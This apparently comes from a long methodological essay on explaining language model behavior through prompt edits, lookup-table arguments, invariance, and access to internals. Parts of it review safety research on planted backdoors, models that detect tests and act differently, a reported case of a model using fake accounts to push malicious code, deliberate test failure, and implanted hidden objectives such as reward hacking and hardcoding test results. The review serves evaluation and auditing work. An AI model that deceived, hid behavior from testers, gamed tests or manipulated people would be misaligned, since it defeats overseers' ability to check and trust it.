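Ullman argued that even a model that passed all the altered stories might not reason about beliefs as people do. When a child passes, psychologists can interpret the result using what they know about how children's minds develop. Without comparable knowledge about a language model, the same answers support a weaker conclusion. Altering the stories is therefore better for ruling out explanations than for establishing one. Failures also need careful interpretation, because Millière and Buckner note that a model may have an ability and still make mistakes when using it, as people do when their attention slips.

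One method they recommend instead is activation patching:

1. Give a model the text "The capital of France is" and save its activations as it answers "Paris".
2. Give it "The capital of Germany is", to which it answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the France prompt.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries information that determines which capital the model names. Editing the prompt could not show this, because an edit changes the input to every later component.

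But access to internals doesn't guarantee an explanation. Siegel and Craver give examples from brain research in which an intervention has a real effect but reveals nothing about the mechanism. Removing a piece of brain may destroy a memory because the tissue next to it swells. Stimulating a region may bring back a memory because the activity spreads to neighboring regions. Prompt edits can cause similar off-target changes.

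### From an edit to a motive

Researchers often want to draw conclusions about a model's goals or beliefs, but in these experiments they can directly change only the text the model reads. That change may alter an internal state, which may in turn alter the behavior.

Suppose a threat of deletion raises an agent's resistance by 20 percentage points, and we think this happens because the agent comes to believe that it will be deleted. Let a be the increase in the chance that it has this belief, b the increase in resistance that the belief produces, and d the effect of the threat by all other routes, such as making the story more dramatic. If these simply add up, then

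measured effect = a × b + d

Very different values can give the same 20 points:

| Invented case | a | b | d | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always believes the threat, but the belief matters little | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 20 points |
| The agent rarely believes the threat, but the belief matters a lot | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 20 points |
| The belief has no effect, and the drama does all the work | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 20 points |

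A manipulation check gives some idea of a, and a placebo edit gives some idea of d. Both depend on the model's outputs, so we have to assume that its statements about the scene reflect the state that guides its actions.

Even an exact value for b would only measure the effect of a *belief*. Inferring a *goal* from that effect is open to an old objection to behaviorism, the view that mental states are just tendencies to behave. Block explains the objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with the example of an ice cream cone. Someone who wants ice cream will take the cone only if they recognize it as ice cream and have no stronger reason to refuse. A desire therefore leads to particular behavior only in combination with other mental states, and several combinations can lead to the same behavior.

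An agent that deliberately fails a test may want to protect itself and believe a threat, or it may want to please the tester and believe that the tester hopes for a low score. Gerson and Aditya could separate these combinations of motive and belief for DeepSeek R1 because each implied a different response to their rewritten test document. If researchers can't name an edit that would produce different responses under the rival combinations, they haven't tested the motive.

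The inference also assumes that the agent treats the scene as real. The effect of the note about testing in *Value Leakage* is among the later results that contradict Holtzman and Tan's 2025 claim that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", which they counted as an advantage over studying people.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block used an imaginary machine to argue that behavior alone can never settle whether something thinks. The machine holds a typed conversation for an hour, and it works like this:

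1. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are always sensible. They might choose the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
2. A person types sentence A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that start with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types sentence C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for the whole hour.

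The machine would reply sensibly to anything the person could have typed. Yet the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list, and Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Suppose a table lists a real language model's replies to every possible prompt, in the same proportions as the model gives them. The table and the model would have the same behavior rates, effects, interactions and attribution scores. Matched pairs of scenarios, such as those in SurvAIval, would also give the same results for both. No experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two, however many edits it used.

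The etiological explanations would still be true of the table. Changing "max" to "a" in the prompt would still change the reply, so the name would be a cause of the mistake. But claims about what happens between prompt and reply would not apply to the table. For example, if the real model worked out the arithmetic before answering, the table would give the same answer without doing any arithmetic at that point.

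The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a thing. Block takes up a version that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviorists were making a claim about what intelligence *is*.

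Someone studying a real model can rule out a full table, though that reply is fair in philosophy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain an entry for each prompt. It has to use some procedure that covers many prompts.

New questions can also provide evidence against memorization. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that lookup can't explain everything language models do, and that some of it must depend on internal representations of features of the text or the world. Someone who can multiply can work out 13 × 12 even if the multiplication table they learned stops at 12 × 12. The best models answered nearly all of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which were newly written, so they couldn't have memorized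 the answers.

But ruling out a complete table still leaves many other possible procedures. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a smaller stock of conversations with tricks, such as turning "you don't agree with me" into a question. Real models may likewise combine general methods with memorized facts and shortcuts. Part I of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats memorization as the default hypothesis, which evidence must rule out. It concludes that the abilities of recent models challenge many of the old objections to neural networks. But it adds that showing these models differ from Block's machine also requires studying how they learn and what happens inside them.

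Under Yetman's conditions, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behavior robust, and the state has a causal role in producing that behavior. Input experiments can test whether the behavior is robust, but showing that a *particular* state has the causal role requires finding that state and changing it.

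Block concludes only that some ways of producing intelligent behavior, like his table, would show that the appearance of intelligence was misleading. He imagines Martians who behave as intelligently as we do but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So a language model doesn't have to work like a brain to have goals. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects even his limited conclusion and argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

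### Whether brittleness helps

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Holtzman and Tan think this makes prompting more useful as a science, though critics often treat it as a reason not to trust prompting. In Holtzman and Tan's view, a model with little context infers a lot from small cues, so its sensitivity reveals what it has learned to respond to. They imagine a comma that seems meaningless to us. In the training data, correct answers to a math problem might follow a well-placed comma 80% of the time and a badly placed one only 40%, and the model could have learned this.

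If a model gave the same answer whatever we changed, we would learn very little about what the answer depends on. But a surprising effect is only a clue until we can predict which other changes will have the same effect. For example, if comma placement explains the model's accuracy, adding a well-placed comma should improve accuracy, and moving it to the wrong place should reduce it. If accuracy goes up and down with no such pattern, that explanation is wrong, and we know only that the model is sensitive to commas. Some apparent brittleness also disappears with better scoring, as Hua and colleagues found.

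In the shutdown experiments, Palisade's and Google DeepMind's orders to accept shutdown were both clear but had different effects. This contrast is a clue, but it won't explain the behavior until someone finds out which difference in wording was responsible.

Brittleness also narrows a causal claim's range of invariance, meaning the range of conditions under which the claim holds. According to Yao, Woodward prefers causal relationships with a large range. Holtzman and Tan's best examples fit that preference. For example, the prompt "think step by step" became an important discovery because it helped across many tasks and model families.

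### Four questions to ask about a study

Both sides of the dispute agree that a complete description of a network isn't enough to explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner say that a whole network written as one enormous mathematical function would be useless as an explanation, and Holtzman and Tan say much the same about its full computational graph. So we can't judge a study by how much detail it contains, and four questions are more helpful.

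**Which what-if questions does the explanation answer?** A reader can answer more of them with a rule about names that suggest a range than with a list of tested prompts. Which answers are useful depends on what the reader can change. Someone who writes prompts needs to know what different wording would do, while a developer who can retrain the model may also need to know where the behavior comes from. Yao similarly sorts explanations by the interventions they make possible.

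**Over what range does it hold?** The study should say which wordings, tasks and models it covered, and where the effect stopped.

**Which rival explanations do the results rule out?** An edit counts against a rival only if the rival predicts a different result from the one observed. If two explanations predict the same result for every edit, the edits can't help us choose between them, no matter how many we make.

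Here is how three earlier experiments do on these questions.

| | Gemma's parameter names | Gemini's shutdown notice | SurvAIval's monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if …? | The names suggested no range | The shutdown came after the task | The tool monitored someone else |
| Range tested | Four pairs of names, one script, one model | One task, three models | One situation, several models |
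| Rival it counts against | A quirk of the letters m-a-x | A strong drive to survive whatever the task | Ordinary labeling mistakes |
| Rivals still open | Gemma misjudged the arithmetic, or used a stock phrase | Gemini was confused, or put the task first | The agent protected itself, or played a familiar role |

**Did it predict edits that the researchers hadn't used to form it?** It's easy to find a story that fits results one has already seen. A better test is to write ten new edits, record whether each should raise or lower the behavior rate, and only then run them. Someone guessing at random would get at least nine directions right with probability

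(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

Correctly predicting the direction of each effect is weak evidence for an explanation if anyone could have guessed it, so it's worth asking someone who favors a rival explanation to make predictions too. The set should also include edits that ought to have no effect, with agreement in advance on how small a change counts as none. Otherwise, an explanation that always predicts an effect could do well simply because the model reacts to any edit.

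## How far results reach beyond the inputs tested

An explanation that correctly predicts how the model responds to nine out of ten new edits has passed a good test, but the experimenter probably wrote those edits for the same few scenarios. Users will send the model many inputs unlike those scenarios, and the explanation may not hold for them. The range of inputs over which an explanation holds is its range of invariance.

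### Deeper and shallower generalizations

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, call one explanation deeper than another if its generalization holds under a wider range of changes to the system under study, regardless of how many other systems follow the same rule. By this measure, trying one pair of prompts on forty models adds less depth to an explanation of Gemma's mistake than trying forty pairs on Gemma.

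One of their examples is a formula for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + unknown influences

The formula helps explain the plant's height, because it shows how the height would change if the gardener used more water. But the explanation is shallow, because it breaks down easily. Pouring a whole season's water on the plant on the last day won't make it much taller, even though the total is the same. A formula that used the amount for each week instead of the total would hold up better. An experimenter who varies how many messages of support an agent receives could run into the same problem if ten messages at once have a different effect from ten spread over a long task.

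A formula can be correct at scattered points and wrong everywhere else. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a formula to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. They suggest that an explanatory rule should hold for all values close to the actual one. For prompts, this means testing close variants of the original wording as well as very different ones.

The most fundamental improvement, in their view, is to make a background condition part of the rule. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but it holds only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also work on Mars. In the invented budget experiment, the rule "support raises approval unless the prompt asks for a check of every line" would likewise be deeper than the average effect, if it is correct, because it also covers the templates where the average is wrong.

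The changes worth testing are those that might break a generalization. A long list of changes that made no difference doesn't show that the generalization is deep, because, as Hitchcock and Woodward point out, any true generalization survives changes in the price of tea in China. A generalization that breaks under some change can still be useful, since *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) allows an invariant generalization to have exceptions.

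This measure of depth has a drawback. In *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that on early versions of the account, a high-level explanation never seems better than a fine-grained one. On those versions, a rule about parameter names could never be better than a list of every calculation inside Gemma, which anyone who writes prompts would find hard to accept.

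### A billion combinations

A scenario with 30 features, each present or absent, has 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. At one reply per second, getting a single reply to each would take 34 years.

Covering every *pair* of values takes only eight prompts. The first prompt contains none of the 30 features. Each feature appears in exactly four of the other seven prompts, and no two features share the same four, which is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four prompts from seven. For any two features, the first prompt covers the case where both are absent. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so at least one prompt contains both features. The sets also differ, so each feature appears in some prompt without the other.

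These eight prompts would therefore trigger any behavior that reliably follows from two particular values. For behaviors that need more values at once, a tester might try random combinations. If a behavior needs k particular values, the chance that at least one of 1,000 random scenarios has them all is

1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Values needed | Share of scenarios that have them all | Chance that 1,000 random scenarios include one |
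|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

The tester would need about 3.1 million scenarios for a 95% chance of including a case that depends on 20 specific values, and more if the behavior doesn't appear every time those values are present.

But features don't combine at random in real use. An urgent request, for example, is also likely to be short and to mention a deadline. If the 20 values often occur together, users could see the behavior often even though it almost never appears in random tests. Testing a sample of real requests avoids this problem but still misses rare combinations.

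Choosing the tests cleverly may not help. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers the search for one exact combination of n yes-or-no features. Each failed test rules out only one combination, and whatever order the tester chooses, the right one could be the last left. The tester may therefore need 2ⁿ − 1 tests, which is over a million for 20 features.

The search is far easier if adding a feature never suppresses the behavior. A prompt with all 30 features will then show the behavior if any prompt does. The tester can delete the features one at a time, restoring any whose deletion stops the behavior. This takes 31 prompts instead of a billion, and it leaves a set of features that produces the behavior only when all of them are present, though there may be other such sets. The assumption is often false. For example, Gomez's written policy against cheating suppressed the behavior.

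### What any finite experiment leaves open

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved a general limit on experiments of this kind. He studied machines with a finite number of internal states, where each input moves the machine to a new state and the state determines the output. He showed that for any finite experiment on an unknown machine, a different machine would have given the same results. If the longest test has 50 inputs, for example, the other machine could count its inputs, match the original for the first 50, and give a different output on the 51st.

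Counting inputs takes extra states, so if the number of states has a known limit, a finite set of tests can determine how a machine will respond to any sequence of inputs. If two machines with at most N states each differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most 2N − 2 inputs. For a lamp with two buttons and at most four internal states, it is therefore enough to try every sequence of up to six presses, resetting the lamp before each one. This takes 127 tests. With at most 20 states, it would take about 550 billion.

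Angluin found a much faster method in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The learner can ask two kinds of question: what the machine does with a particular sequence, and whether a proposed model of the machine is correct. If the model is wrong, the learner gets a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the machine disagree. A set of lecture notes, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, presents a version that works roughly like this:

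1. Keep a list of sequences that lead to different states, and a list of follow-up sequences that tell those states apart.
2. Extend each listed sequence by one input and try the follow-ups. If the results match those of a listed sequence, treat the two as leading to the same state. If they match none, add the new sequence to the list.
3. When there is nothing more to add, build a model from the list and ask whether it is correct.
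4. If it isn't, use the counterexample to find the step where the model first goes wrong. This reveals a new state and a new follow-up. Return to step 2.

Suppose the lamp lights when someone has pressed button b 3, 7, 11, ... times, and button a does nothing. The learner's first model has one state and a lamp that never lights. The counterexample "bbb" reveals a second state. In the second model the lamp still never lights, so "bbb" works as a counterexample again and leads the learner to the remaining two states. The third model is correct. For N states and two buttons, the method takes at most N models and 3N² tests, plus a small number of tests to locate errors. With 20 states, that is roughly 1,300 tests instead of 550 billion.

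Nobody can say whether the model is correct when the system is a chatbot, but the method depends on that question. As Fisman recounts in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, Angluin showed that neither kind of question is enough for efficient learning without the other. Her practical substitute is to compare the model's predictions with the system's outputs on random inputs and accept the model if they all match. As with the shutdown tests that showed no failures, this only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would still pass 300 checks about 5% of the time. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the checks. It also allows errors on one input in a million, which matter for a system with many millions of users.

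A language model that reads a limited number of tokens has a finite number of states, but far too many to test them all, since there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens alone. To say anything about untested prompts, a tester has to assume that the model processes most of them alike. Every efficient method in the earlier sections relies on an assumption like this. Fractional designs assume that complicated interactions are small, and SPEX assumes that only a few sets of words matter. These assumptions are about the procedure inside the model. Tests on new inputs can support them, as they did for SPEX on film reviews, but only for similar inputs.

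### Behavior that someone has hidden

Assuming that a model has no strange exceptions is least safe when somebody has a reason to put one there. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor in the model and keep a secret key to it. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by altering it slightly, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount.

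"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how someone training a model can hide a backdoor that is activated with a secret key. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the honest one give different answers. This is true even if the tester can query both models, though a real tester seldom has an honest copy for comparison. If the assumptions are correct, no set of prompts or edits that a tester could design in a reasonable time would expose the backdoor. For some simple training methods, seeing the weights and the training data wouldn't help either.

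The result concerns deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this kind of protection can't arise when the hidden behavior enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If an attacker can train a model to recognize the trigger from such examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn to recognize it too. An outside tester would still need examples of the trigger, and finding them is usually the hardest part.

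### When a model can recognize a test

A model can behave differently outside tests without any secret key if something in its input distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyzes this case with a few definitions:

- An *evaluation regime* is a fixed test procedure, which can produce only a finite set of interactions.
- A *policy* gives the probability of each action, based on the interaction so far and on any other clue available to the model.
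- A model is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a clue that carries information about whether it is in the test. The model needn't form the thought "this is a test". A habit of responding differently to a certain format is enough.
- Two hypotheses about a model are *indistinguishable* under a regime if they give every possible test result the same probability.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees only the finite set of interactions, that policies may depend on the clue, and that at least two possible policies agree on everything in the tested set but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can provide evidence for one such policy over another, because each possible set of results is equally likely under both.

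Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. Blue guardrails always surround a bridge on the grid in the tests but appear only half the time in use. A robust agent avoids the lava either way, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs of each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In use, the rates rose to 0.024% and 48.4%.

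The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that two such policies exist. It doesn't depend on evaluation awareness, and neither did Moore's result. Evaluation awareness matters mainly because it stops random checks from solving the problem. Random checks, whether 300 or 300,000, put a limit on a model's error rate only if the model behaves during them as it would in ordinary use.

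The theorem doesn't show that any particular model behaves well only when tested. Tests can still reveal failures and measure behavior within the regime. The theorem applies equally to a model that deliberately hides its behavior and to one that is merely brittle, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

The same paper gives a limit on how far behavior can differ between tests and use:

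V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any behavior between tests and ordinary use, and I is the information, in nats, that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and ordinary use are equally common, and the only clue to which is which is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, so no behavior rate can differ by more than about 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 86 points, which rules out very little. Making tests resemble real use is therefore worthwhile even when the resemblance is imperfect. But the limit applies to rates averaged over all inputs, so behavior could still change drastically on a very rare input.

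Current models evidently do pick up such clues. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model scored each transcript using readings from inside the audited model. The judge flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. That effect matters more than the percentage, because a model could suspect every test and still act as it would outside tests.

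Holtzman and Tan's remark that language models have no observer effects is true only in a narrow sense. Unlike a human volunteer, a model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier experiments, so researchers can run many versions of an experiment on it in parallel. But the prompt can still reveal to the model that it is in an experiment.

### Making suspicion part of the experiment

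An experimenter can vary how much a scenario looks like a test and cross this factor with the edit under study. The crudest way is to tell the model it is being tested, as some of the agent studies did. A subtler way is to make the scenario more realistic by replacing an obviously invented company name or adding the clutter of a real inbox. The interaction between the two factors shows whether the edit's effect depends on how test-like the scenario looks.

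Making a scenario look less like a test could help with a current disagreement. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. As signs of a test become weaker, the good behavior should persist if it comes from training and deteriorate if it comes from awareness.

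With strong assumptions, we could even estimate what a model would do if it suspected nothing. Let s be the share of runs in which it suspects a test, t the rate of bad behavior in those runs, and u the rate in the others. The overall rate is

s × t + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a more realistic scenario lowers the share of runs in which the model suspects a test from 90% to 60%, and bad behavior rises from 4% to 10%. If the model misbehaves at one fixed rate when suspicious and another when unsuspecting, those rates are 2% and 22%. An unsuspecting model would then misbehave more than twice as often as either version of the test showed.

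The answer depends heavily on s. If the true levels of suspicion were 95% and 80%, the same results would give u = 42%. Counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to measure s. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

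A model's stated suspicion that it is in a simulation may also have little to do with its behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

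The equations also assume that added realism changes behavior only by reducing suspicion, but a realistic inbox also gives an agent more to read and consider. If realism makes no difference, the model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have recognized every version as a test. A clear difference is more informative because it shows that at least one version misrepresents how the model would behave in use.

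One way around the problem is to experiment during real use. A company that sends a model thousands of requests a day can randomly vary their wording or layout and compare the results, and nothing will mark those requests as a test. It can't study threats of deletion or opportunities for blackmail this way, because those experiments need invented situations so that no one is harmed.

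## Comparing input experiments with access to internals

Experiments on inputs, including those a company runs during real use, cover only the inputs someone sends. Reading a model's weights and activations might do better by showing what causes a behavior and what the model would do in cases nobody has tried.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues make the strongest general argument for this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They compare black-box testing to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. Testers have to guess which inputs matter and, as Moore's result also implies, can't rule out a failure with a finite number of queries alone. With access to internals, auditors could study a model's components separately, use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, and fine-tune it to see whether harmful abilities reappear. Casper and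 colleagues argue that auditors who thoroughly understood a model's computation could even predict its behavior for broad classes of inputs, though they acknowledge that scaling up such analysis is an open problem.

One of their examples is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box testers can only try many conversations and look for signs of this. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model reliably doesn't tailor its answers. The reasoning is sound, but this condition would rarely hold, because any model that can repeat what the user said must carry that information somewhere. Finding the information in the activations wouldn't show that the model uses it to choose an answer.

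*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests have the advantage of faithfully showing how the system would behave in practice, whereas someone still has to connect a reading of activations to behavior.

Queries can also be enough when a model has few inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained small models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical variables and planted flaws in some of them, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also wrote a formula to imitate each model. For two neural networks, the formulas explained 94.7% of the variation in the model's output when it had only queries, and 95.1% when it also had the weights. The argument for looking inside language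 models is stronger because they accept far more inputs, but it needs testing on them.

### Predicting what an edit will do

The most direct test so far is the study that produced the randomNum example. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Collect 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
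2. **Screen.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flag unexpected behavior, and write a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. **Investigate.** Let an agent run 5 to 15 experiments like the one that renamed max and min.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak investigations.

An investigation costs about $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Because the explanations may be partly wrong, Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers for their test.

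Mayne and colleagues tested models' explanations of themselves using counterfactual simulatability, the idea that a good explanation of a model's behavior should help someone predict what the model would do with a different input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed measuring this by precision, which is whether the predictions match the model's actual behavior, and generality, which is how widely the explanation applies beyond the original input.

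CHIVE turns each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. CHIVE leaves out edits with effects in between, because 30 responses per version are too few to classify them reliably. The false claims aren't obviously false, since they come from edits the investigating agent thought worth trying.

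A predictor model then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some runs, it can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the activations of the model under study:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a single activation in ordinary prose.
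- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label such as a topic.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
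|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight, but neither helped.

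The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't indicate that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly became more doubtful of the claim.

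In another case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the default value from an unrelated tool's description, and changing that default stopped the behavior. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. With those descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter, although it had been right when given only the conversation.

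The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but not the connection between them. Of 479 true claims that a feature caused a behavior, only three appeared explicitly in the autoencoder's output. Weaker hints of the connection were common, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised the score by 0.001.

Models might have better access to their own internals than any tool provides. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen's behavior. If Qwen could use information about itself that Llama lacked, it should have predicted Qwen's behavior better than Llama did. The two did about equally well, and did so again when both were trained on claims about Llama.

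### What the result leaves open

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations would nearly reveal it. The result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, or to methods that trace a computation through the weights. The activations may not contain the connection between feature and behavior, or they may contain it but require better tools to extract it.

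The choice of claims also matters. The researchers kept behaviors with a concrete cause that a single, reproducible edit could expose. They got the same result without these filters, but every claim still came from an edit that somebody could run, and in practice anyone able to sample from the model would run it.

Access to internals matters most when no clean edit to the input exists, for example when we want to know whether a model that behaved well privately suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for using internals in such cases, since a tool that can't help with questions we can check deserves less trust on those we can't. That is reasonable, but detecting a suspicion requires finding a state, which the tools often managed, while CHIVE's claims require connecting a cause to an effect.

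### Searching for implanted behaviors

Other studies do ask auditors to find something inside the model. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and see whether auditors can discover it. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), where human teams had different levels of access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which involved exploiting the system that rewarded it. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped. But with four teams and several techniques in use, we can't tell from the game how much the internals contributed.

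AuditBench makes such games repeatable by replacing the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess it. They then ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

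With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings of ordinary text, which the model under study continued outside the usual chat format. A similar tool that had the model under study write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and another that had it continue a response someone else had started reached 51.6%.

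Without the second model to write varied inputs, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat. The agent often ignored them or used them badly. Much of the improvement therefore came from automating the search. One of these tools relies on prefill, which is unavailable on some of the newest models.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only when the researchers had trained the model in certain ways. The table compares the average success rate of five such tools with that of plain chat.

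| How the behavior was implanted | Training against confessing | Difference from plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behavior | Cleaned-up responses as good examples | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behavior | Cleaned-up responses as good examples | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behavior | The same, plus confessions as bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behavior | The same, plus confessions as bad examples | −3.8 points |

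On some models, the gains were much larger than these averages. One set of models had learned from documents to be skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the version with the milder training against confessing, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Automated prompting did slightly better, with 15. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but having the model write the user's messages did. It invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

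A tool can also find good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of competition problems, but the agent asked general coding questions instead of checking for cheating. A stronger agent might have used the same evidence better, so AuditBench measures how well a tool and an agent work together, not how much information the internals contain.

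### Why implanted behaviors are easier to read

Training a model intensively on one subject can leave traces of that subject throughout its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through models from before and after such training. They measured the difference in activations over the first five tokens, then added it to the trained model's activations as it answered unrelated requests. A model trained on false facts about baking then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about making cakes.

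An agent with information from the models' internals was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces that training left in the internals.

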